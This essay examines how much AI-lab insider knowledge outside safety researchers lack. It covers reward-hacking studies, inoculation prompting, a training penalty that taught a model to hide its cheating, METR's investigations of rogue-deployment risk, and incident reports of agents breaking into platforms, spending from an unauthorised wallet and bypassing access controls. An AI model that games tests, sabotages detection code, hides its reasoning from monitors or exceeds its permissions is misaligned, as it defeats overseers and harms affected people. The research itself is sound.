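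| Method | Brief supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning and long RL | In RL, a model can find its own ways to cheat |
| Safety training | Finished before the experiment starts | Combined with training for skills | It may remove a fault or only hide it from simple tests |
| Chain of thought | Often absent | Long, and open to pressure from the grading | It may become a less reliable record of the model's reasoning |
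| Corrections | None | Staff respond to warning signs during the run | Repeated fixes may remove the signs and leave the cause |

These are reasons to doubt an outside result, but only an experiment under production conditions can show whether the doubt is justified. Anthropic has published an experiment run under conditions close to those.

### Learning to cheat in real training environments

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model in coding environments from the company's production training. An environment is a set of tasks and a program that grades the model's attempts. In these environments, the model could cheat by ending its own program with a success signal before any test ran, returning an object that compared as equal to any answer, or rewriting the test report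 to read "passed".

The team began with a pre-trained model and told it about these tricks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that discussed them. They then trained the model with RL. It learned to cheat, since cheating scored well, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help with a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

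Anthropic then applied a common form of safety training, which rewards good behaviour in ordinary conversation. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An outsider who asked this model the original emergent misalignment questions could easily have judged it safe.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means adding a line to the model's instructions during RL that presents cheating as acceptable. With that line, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns to be a bad assistant in general, and that giving it permission limits what it learns to cheating.

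The study supports the first two steps of the argument about outsiders, that labs hold unpublished know-how and that some of it bears on safety. One line in the training instructions greatly changed how the model behaved, and no system card is likely to mention that line. The study is weaker evidence about the Claude models Anthropic sells, because the researchers had supplied the tricks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) says that Anthropic reportedly had great trouble getting Claude to discover such tricks unaided.

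### Reproducing the study with open models

A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute wanted to study why cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. It did not know the details of Anthropic's post-training or environments and could not get Claude's weights, so it could not tell whether the effect existed anywhere else. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes how the team rebuilt the experiment publicly with two models from the open Olmo 3 series and two of OpenAI's open-weight models. The team generated about 70,000 documents describing the three tricks and gave the models programming-contest problems with the same loopholes. For the RL it used DAPO, which the ByteDance team had published a year earlier.

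The models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the version with documents, both Olmo models learned the tricks and neither OpenAI model did. On a test that gave it the chance to frame a colleague, the worst Olmo run did so in 65 per cent of trials, yet it gave misaligned answers to the original emergent misalignment questions only 2.5 per cent of the time. A second run of the same model, with a different random seed, framed the colleague in 39 per cent of trials. Training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any RL began, which had not happened at Anthropic.

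Golechha and colleagues also had to fix Anthropic's tests, which worked well for Claude but sometimes counted a small model's gibberish as strategic scheming. One test required the model to decode a simple cipher before it could misbehave. Most of the open models scored zero because they couldn't decode it, so the team dropped the test.

Yudelson and Ivanov got a clearer negative result in June 2026. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, in more varied coding environments and let the models discover the loopholes without documents or hints. The OpenAI model often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It sometimes replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success, which defeated tests the researchers had thought safe. Both models also cheated more in some environments they had never seen. But they scored about zero on the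 six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

The pair then tried to provoke the effect by adding a notice partway through training that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The model cheated less for a short time, then went back to it, and its wider behaviour did not change.

One explanation is that outsiders are missing something important about production training. Their models may be too small, or their loopholes so simple that the model memorises them. Another is that Anthropic's effect depends on how Anthropic produced it. The invented documents may have taught the model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov ruled out a third explanation, that their two models are immune to emergent misalignment, because both developed it after ordinary fine-tuning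 on bad data.

This is a mild form of the experimenter's regress, because nobody can say whose experiment was the proper test without knowing how general the effect is. The amount of cheating doesn't settle the question, since both outside groups produced plenty of it. Anthropic could resolve this by repeating the outsiders' experiment on its own models, or by letting outsiders run their experiment in the production environments.

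Both groups thank MacDiarmid and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic for conversations about the work. Those conversations may have saved them some mistakes, but did not give them the environments or the weights. This case therefore gives little support to the third step of the argument, that know-how passes only through personal contact, because the outsiders lacked a set of files, which personal contact had not brought them. There is more support for the fourth step, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time. The UK team published its version four months after Anthropic's study but could not reliably produce the effect it wanted to investigate.

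### Where inoculation prompting came from

Outsiders described inoculation prompting before Anthropic's production study appeared. Researchers at University College London, McGill University, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit, published the technique in October 2025 in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025).

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the team added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

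The same method worked on emergent misalignment. The team put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three sets of training data, and misaligned answers became much rarer with all three. One set contained only harmless but odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it had still made the model somewhat misaligned. A similar instruction that didn't mention bad behaviour had no such effect. The method also protected a model against examples that someone had planted to make it misbehave whenever a secret word appeared. The trainers only had to mention that an unusual word might trigger bad behaviour, without knowing which word it was.

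An earlier form of the idea appeared in the first emergent misalignment experiments, where training on insecure code did little harm if the user had asked for such code, for instance for a class. Tan and colleagues argue that the request worked as an inoculation. In the same month, Nevan Wichers and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, published a paper on the same method under the same name, so the two groups had presumably been in touch. The two papers don't show who thought of the method first, but outsiders clearly developed and tested it with a public fine-tuning service and small open models.

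Only a lab could test whether the method would still work in production RL, and the open evidence on RL is mixed. When Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions on a small Olmo model, misbehaviour rates on two tests were highest with the inoculation prompts, roughly the reverse of Anthropic's finding. But the rates were low and the uncertainty wide, and the team agreed with a reader that it was hard to conclude much. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a 4-billion-parameter model to compare inoculation with penalties for cheating that a monitor detects. Its best remedies performed about as well as training in an environment without loopholes.

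### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026 Google disclosed a mistake in one of its training runs. Graders often penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and in this run the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer, but features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the real increase in cheating, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

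In a similar run at Google, staff had removed the reasoning from the grader's view, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although one pair of runs is limited evidence. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

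Suppose Google had released a model with this fault and an outsider wanted to find it. She would need the full chain of thought, which companies often hide or summarise. She could then give the model 1,000 tasks with loopholes. If it cheated on 200 of them, its chain of thought would not mention the cheating in roughly 73 cases, and she would rightly conclude that its reasoning was an unreliable guide to its behaviour. She would not know that the figure had been about 22 at the start of training, or that a misplaced penalty had raised it. To find that cause, she would need earlier checkpoints or a record of the grading.

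Other causes can produce the same symptom, and Golechha and colleagues found one by accident while replicating Anthropic's study. When they penalized their models for drifting too far from a reference copy, the models more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. The DAPO team had removed this penalty, and DeepSeek had kept it small. A reader of the report deleted one released model's whole chain of thought and let the model continue. It cheated in all 20 samples, so the written reasoning apparently no longer affected whether it cheated. The finding rests on only a few runs, and Golechha and colleagues call for more work. If it holds, DeepSeek's model and the DAPO team's could differ in how far their reasoning can be trusted, despite their similar mathematics scores.

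Researchers outside the big labs already avoid putting pressure on a model's reasoning where they can. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a speaker describes an experiment to reduce scheming in which the RL stage rewarded only the model's actions and ignored the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The speaker says that rewarding the reasoning risks teaching the model to trick whatever grades it. The earlier supervised stage did put some pressure on the reasoning, because the model learned from written examples.

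A lab can create the same kind of pressure without any penalty. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes a team that notices alarming reasoning halfway through training and adds examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thinking. The pattern would show up only in a log of what staff saw and how they responded, not in any single dataset.

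Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for scheming, wants outside assessors to see intermediate checkpoints, training data and logs. It proposes starting with old training runs, or with just the data used between two checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, lists users' privacy, security and trade secrets among companies' reasons to hesitate. A company can keep bulky secrets, such as training data, on its own machines and have assessors work there. This does not protect secrets short enough for an assessor to remember, for which Apollo suggests confidentiality agreements.

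### Training a character

Companies also train their models to have character traits such as curiosity, honesty or a willingness to disagree with the user. Anthropic has published a constitution setting out the values it wants Claude to have. It has published far less about how it turns the constitution into training data, how much of this data it uses and when in training it uses it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gives character training as his main example of something that employees know about and the public does not.

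Outsiders have built their own version of character training. In late 2025 Sharan Maiya and colleagues released *Open Character Training*, with code, data and models. They wrote short constitutions for eleven characters, including a humorous one and a malevolent one, and had a stronger model answer questions in each character. They trained small open-weight models to prefer these answers to their own, then trained them further on text in which the models reflected on their own character. The paper shows that people can write down a working method that others can run on modest equipment. It doesn't prove that outsiders could have managed this alone, because Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was one of the four co-authors. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how closely the method resembles how Anthropic trains Claude.

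That uncertainty affects other safety research. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a lack of character training may be one reason their models did not become consistently misaligned. They think emergent misalignment happens when a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Many open-weight models have such a weak sense of who they are that they struggle to give their own name, and they may never make that shift. If so, outsiders who work only on such models could underestimate a risk that is larger in a model with a strong character, like Claude. The UK team has proposed testing this by training a character into an open model before repeating the RL.

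### Which inside knowledge matters

Shlegeris thinks the most important type of information insiders have is how their company trains its current models to be safe, including which problems tend to come up and how staff deal with them. He thinks architecture, like most algorithmic secrets, matters little, and that none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 is important for understanding alignment.

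The evidence for his claim about safety training is fairly good. At Anthropic, one line in the instructions determined whether a model that cheated also sabotaged its developers' work. At Google, a penalty in the wrong place made a model hide more of its cheating. In both cases, an outsider with only the finished model would have struggled to work out what had happened.

But insiders may not understand their own safety training very well. In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind took the pre-trained versions of two Gemini models and gave them only the supervised fine-tuning from Gemini's training. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that on most safety tests, including one for reward hacking, the results were remarkably close to those of the production models, which had also gone through RL. This surprised the team, whose members had access to the training data and code but were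 wrong about which stage made Gemini safe. For outsiders this is mildly good news, since supervised fine-tuning is the easiest stage for them to study. One reader's less flattering explanation is that Google's RL for safety doesn't do much, and the tests may also not have measured what RL changed. The team warns against extending the result to other companies' models. A month later, Apollo Research reported that production RL does make models more inclined to seek reward.

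The claim about architecture has held up less well. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's new Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. A model of this kind can run some of its layers several times before it produces the next token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This matters to people who hope to oversee models by reading their chain of thought. Shlegeris had limited his claim to architectures like those already in use, and a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it down would arguably fall outside it. Still, an outsider who followed his advice to ignore architecture would have missed this development.

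He also says that most knowledge of misalignment does not depend on details such as RL algorithms and hyperparameters, the adjustable settings of a training run. The UK team's result with the drift penalty is a possible counterexample, because the penalty is one of these settings. But the result came from outside the labs and the code is public, so it shows that a technical detail can matter, not that insiders are better placed to know about it.

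A better test of which details matter might be whether they change what the model is rewarded for or what people can see of its reasoning. By that test, where a penalty is applied and whether the model uses recurrent depth both matter, while fixes for loss spikes mostly don't. All of these details can be written down, which again counts against the claim that such know-how can be passed on only through personal contact. An employee's sense of when a worrying transcript justifies stopping a training run may be an exception, but Anthropic's study and Google's disclosure contain little about how staff make that decision.

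Some employees have told Shlegeris that they moderately changed their views on misalignment risk once they saw how their company trained its models and dealt with problems. Others at frontier labs said the private information had not changed their minds much.

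## How long findings stay inside the labs

Lab employees disagree about how much private information changed their minds, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much she is missing. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris guessed that the information he would get from a job at a frontier lab would be worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The length of the lead matters to the fourth step of the argument about outsiders, that they cannot rebuild know-how in time, because an outsider can plan around a lead of ten weeks much more easily than one of two years.

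### The crystal ball

Shlegeris imagined joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and learning what its employees normally learn. He compared this with knowing today everything he would otherwise know n months from now, and estimated that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if n were about 2.5. The lab staff he consulted gave similar answers, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

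The figure compares the value of two sets of information, so it does not mean that outsiders learn each secret 2.5 months late. The crystal ball would show him published work and rumours about every company, while the job would show him the private business of one. Some of that business, such as how a lab trains its model's character, may never come out, in which case the ball would never show it. A low number could mean that insiders know little of value, or that the next few months of public news are worth a great deal.

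Shlegeris thinks companies now release models soon after they finish training and testing them, so employees see new abilities only slightly before the public does. Insiders are sometimes surprised too. The success of ChatGPT astonished even people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most people at American labs had expected.

Evidence that appears after a release can be better than what the lab had before it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests since the release suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields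 and because nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

Labs have also kept important findings secret. Besides the reinforcement learning behind o1, Shlegeris mentions the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them, and knowing them earlier would have helped outsiders forecast progress. He also thinks OpenAI staff knew long before others that more reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. A lab could have explained either finding in a short paper, so this knowledge was concealed rather than tacit.

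### Whose lead the estimate measures

Shlegeris has unusually good contacts for an outsider and talks to researchers at frontier labs all the time. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what sound like important company secrets. He often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another.

A doctoral student who relies on papers would learn much more from the same job than Shlegeris would. If she heard most news three months after he did, adding that delay to his figure would put the job's value to her at about 5.5 months. The three months are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much earlier rumours arrive than papers. His position gives some support to the third step of the argument, that know-how passes only through personal contact. But his contacts mostly pass on news, which they could put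 in an email if their employers allowed it.

Employees do not all know the same things either, because labs restrict some information to certain employees. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from that of someone like him to that of the company's chief executive. Taken literally, this would put the chief executive less than five months ahead of him. Outside evaluators also restrict information internally. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, comments on its investigation of Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, but she did not see the unredacted version of her colleagues' report.

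The estimate also leaves out skill, because Shlegeris counts only information and sets aside other advantages of a lab job, such as using the newest models for research. Learning how a training run ended would not give him practice in rescuing one. Nuclear weapon designers had the documents but still needed about five years of working beside senior colleagues to become useful. If lab staff build up similar judgement, a few years at a lab could be worth far more than the estimate suggests. The 2.5-month figure is therefore not evidence that tacit knowledge matters little.

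### Delays on record

Dated events provide a rough check on the guess. Shlegeris gives dates for GPT-4, o1 and Anthropic's first Mythos model. The more recent examples in the table below concern safety more directly.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, the company began to publish reports of its agents' misbehaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six reports under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 incidents by 16 October, most from May or June. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

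Anthropic had a more subtle gap between what it knew and what it published. In its public risk report of August, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its work, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a sentence the public learned of in November.

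| Information | When insiders had it, or could have | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable GPT-4 was | End of pre-training | Release of the model | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's work on the reasoning model o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| How capable Anthropic's Mythos was | Start of internal use | Publication of test results | About 1 month |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of a wiki | May 2026 | Early September 2026 | More than 3 months |
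| Most of OpenAI's 19 listed incidents | May or June 2026 | By mid-October 2026 | Up to about 5 months |
| Anthropic's private doubt about the factor of 2 | August 2026 | November 2026 | About 3 months |

The delays since the start of 2026 are shorter than those for GPT-4 and o1, which fits Shlegeris's view that competition has reduced the insiders' lead. But the delays are not strictly comparable. After pre-training, OpenAI still had to turn GPT-4 into a usable product, and in November 2023 its staff had an early project rather than the finished o1. With Mythos, Anthropic published test results for a model it did not plan to release at the time, so outsiders could read about its abilities but not study them.

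Counting from the incident dates also overstates how long OpenAI's staff knew about incidents before the public did. On 26 June one of its models found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it without permission. The public heard about this sixteen weeks later, but OpenAI did not discover it until September. OpenAI had found three of the four incidents published in mid-October only in August or September, so its staff knew about those three at most about two and a half months before the public. The most recent of the 19 incidents happened on 6 October and was on the public page within ten days.

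Some of these reports contain details about training that outsiders usually lack. One agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Its chain of thought had included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The model that graded its work did not consistently flag the behaviour, and marked some of the answers correct. Such marks can teach a model to repeat the behaviour, so someone studying why agents break rules would want to know about them. This example supports the argument's second step, that some of the labs' unpublished know-how is relevant to safety.

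Until a company publishes its incidents, outsiders have only its word for how serious they are. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 6 October that none of the incidents still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public. By 16 October, OpenAI had labelled two of the new ones "critical". Altman may still have been right, since the earlier incidents included the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody outside the company could have checked his claim when he made it.

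### Internal models and public ones

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It includes a rare comparison of a lab's internal models with its public ones. The appendix lists four unreleased models, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Anthropic trained the newest, Model 4, in September and October.

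Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. Anthropic had estimated in the spring that its models' scores rose by about 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by nearly 29 a year afterwards. The 4.1-point gap between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 amounts to about seven weeks of progress at the faster rate, or about three months at the slower one.

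So a lead of seven weeks in late 2026 covers as much progress as a lead of three months did before. Shlegeris makes the same point about his own estimate of two months, which could cover far more progress if AI research sped up sharply.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report. If either is a version of Model 4, the public waited only a month or two for it. But one of the four models on METR's list dates from 2022, and Anthropic never released it.

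An outsider who sees only public models can also misjudge the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) argues that someone with only the public scores could have seen a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic had earlier estimated that its progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before, and the estimate rose to about 1.9 with the internal models included. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

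Some well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they had little excuse, because people at the labs had been saying publicly that progress was fast, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 system card. Outsiders who doubted that figure may not have been good at judging which company statements to believe, a skill Collins found hard to acquire from print.

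Outsiders still cannot examine most of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Seeing the redacted evidence did not settle every question, as METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. That opinion became public sixteen weeks after 15 July.

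The gap may now be widening. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones, which seems a larger difference than four points on an index. They may have meant newer models, or the index may understate the difference because the best models are close to the maximum score on its tests. Some employees no longer think the strongest models can be released safely, and both companies have debated keeping future ones internal.

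Shlegeris expected something similar for a different reason. He thought competition would keep pushing companies to release quickly in the near term. But if a lab's own AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, the lab would feel less pressure to release anything, and outsiders might also hear less gossip. They would then be least informed when the stakes were highest, and the public might learn of a decision only after it had become irreversible. In the Axios account, labs hold models back out of caution, which is a better motive than commercial advantage but leaves outsiders equally uninformed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

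Disclosure laws could partly make up for this delay. California's SB 53 already requires companies to report every three months on the risks of the models they use internally, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office. Outside safety researchers benefit only if someone publishes the contents.

### Safety research that stays unpublished

Every finding in the table eventually became public. Research that a lab never publishes has no delay to measure, so any list of delays leaves it out and makes outsiders look better informed than they are.

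Some safety research stays inside the labs. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, collects statements from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons, and that most of this work was unpublished. OpenAI's Leo Gao said that most of the company's research on existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) was published, though he allowed that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks.

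The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish, and that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. The policy was not specific to safety, but former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Two senior researchers at Anthropic described a freer policy, under which teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

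The essay says most of the unpublished work probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. A good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and many improvements are useful engineering but not new enough for a journal. Security is another legitimate reason. A description of a successful jailbreak helps attackers, and a method for understanding a model may also show competitors how to make theirs more capable. Some researchers worry that future models will learn to misbehave from training on text about models that did.

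Other motives are harder to defend. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It might also prefer not to publicise a remedy it considers too expensive to use. The essay calls such deliberate withholding "safety hoarding". Its best evidence is from another industry: in a 2025 study, people at self-driving car companies said their employers were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. In AI, a former policy researcher at OpenAI said it had become much harder to publish a paper describing a problem if it offered no solution. The statements about AI labs show that some work stays private and that public relations sometimes play a part, but not how often.

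This supports the first step of the argument, that labs hold unpublished know-how, well, but it supports the third much less. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which favours people who live near the labs and know the staff. But a completed study awaiting approval is explicit knowledge, and the company could release it the same day.

Agreements between companies may not help outsiders. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement may save the labs from repeating one another's work, but it does not include university researchers.

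### What a delay does to a six-month project

Suppose an outsider starts a six-month project on a question that a lab has recently answered but not yet published. If labs hold such results for 2.5 months, and the lab is equally likely to have finished at any point during the 2.5 months before she starts, she will find out about five weeks into the project on average. Under a six-month embargo, she will find out after three months on average, halfway through her project. If the lab never publishes, she will finish without knowing that the lab had already answered her question.

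Duplicated work is sometimes useful. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's reward hacking study, its different results raised the question of how general the effect was. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and avoid an obvious topic because they assume the labs have covered it. If every outside group does this, the topic may go unstudied.

For a study of one particular model, the length of the project matters more than the lab's lead. If Anthropic keeps replacing its models about every ten weeks, an outsider who spends six months studying the newest public model will finish after two or three newer ones have been released. An employee who spent six months on an internal model seven weeks ahead of that one would have much the same problem. The outsider would gain more by getting a first result out in three months than by closing the seven-week gap.

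The labs' lead matters more to an outside researcher when the next generation of models differs in the respect she is studying. Sources told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Someone who spent the following six months improving ways to read public models' chain of thought could end up with a tool that works only on older models. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment faced less of this risk because the effect appeared in many models.

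An outside researcher could avoid the worst losses by talking to lab employees before she starts a project. They may not be able to describe an unpublished result, but they might be free to tell her whether they would spend six months on her question themselves. A strict employer might forbid even that, because if employees answer about four topics and stay silent about a fifth, she can infer something about the fifth.

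## METR's investigations inside AI companies in 2026

Outsiders can learn much more when a company formally agrees to answer their questions. METR carried out two investigations on those terms in 2026. In the spring it sent a questionnaire to four companies, and in the summer two of its staff and a colleague spent six days at OpenAI. Few outsiders have the skill and contacts to get this much access to frontier labs, so others have probably missed whatever METR failed to learn.

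### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The report examined the risk that a company's own AI agents, working inside the company, would escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, such as how their staff used those models. Safety assessments usually cover one model at the time of its release, but METR looked at whole companies, and it thinks doing this periodically is a more promising way to assess the risk from misaligned agents.

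According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

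Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests, which included eight open-ended challenge tasks, and some came from incidents the companies reported to METR privately. On other points, METR had to take the companies' word. For example, it judged that people could probably catch misbehaving agents by monitoring their reasoning. It based this judgment partly on the companies' descriptions of their models' architecture and their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

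In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026), who helped run the project, describes how METR got its answers. METR had to work out its argument about risk beforehand so that it could write questions to fill in each part. Every question's link to misalignment had to be obvious to the company. METR's contact at each company then passed the answers up the chain, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response".

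The companies could also redact what they had told METR, at their own discretion. For months, until the companies had decided what to remove, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. METR's work inside Anthropic was more secretive still. One researcher spent three weeks there testing how the company monitors its agents, and he had to hide from his own manager how the work was going.

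METR could ask about specific worries but could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". For example, it asked whether any company's models had an architecture that let them reason in something other than English, and all four companies said theirs did not.

### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

An investigator can justify a question in advance only if they already know why the answer might matter. Justifying questions in advance works well enough for familiar kinds of secrets. METR knew why a hidden form of reasoning would be dangerous, so it could ask about one and defend the question.

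It works badly for mismatched salience, because nobody can justify a question about a detail she does not know exists. One example is the penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy during reinforcement learning. The UK AI Security Institute noticed by accident that this penalty might make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Someone who had not heard of that result would have no reason to ask a company about the penalty, and if she asked on a hunch, she could not quickly show how it related to risk. The company's engineers would see an ordinary setting not worth mentioning. A full description of the training process would at least have included the penalty among the other settings, and a later reader who knew of the result could have picked it out.

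Even a well-aimed question can miss a problem. The companies' statement about legible reasoning, as METR summarises it, covers only what they did on purpose. In the run that Google disclosed in October, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's reasoning by mistake. A company that had made the same mistake could truthfully have made that statement. *Total research transparency would be nice* notes that several companies have reported such accidents.

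One of Cotra's friends compared the questionnaire to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owners whether they know of any doors that might be unlocked. An honest "no" would mean only that the owners had not noticed one. Hosts at the laser laboratories answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, but the visitors could at least look around the room.

The answers also go out of date. METR asked about architectures in the spring, and by September the press was reporting that OpenAI's new Astra model would use recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The companies' answer may have been accurate when they gave it.

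Besides asking an open question, METR would have needed the right to follow up by asking why a company did something in a certain order or what it had tried before. Companies left to describe their training in their own words tend to produce the single page that appears in a system card.

Cotra's essay discusses a far more radical remedy, which the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of AI development, proposed as part of an arms-control deal between the United States and China. The public could see nearly everything that a researcher at an AI company can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives better decisions by governments and companies as its main reason, followed by protection against abuse of power. Cotra likes that outsiders would no longer have to specify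 in advance which information would be relevant, and could discuss their thinking with anyone from the first day.

She also calls the plan a very tall order. The companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, so she expects a more limited system built on outside auditors. Trying the full plan would be close to a direct test of how much of the labs' know-how is tacit, because anything able outsiders still could not understand with access to all the code and experiments would be a strong candidate for tacit knowledge.

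### Six days at OpenAI

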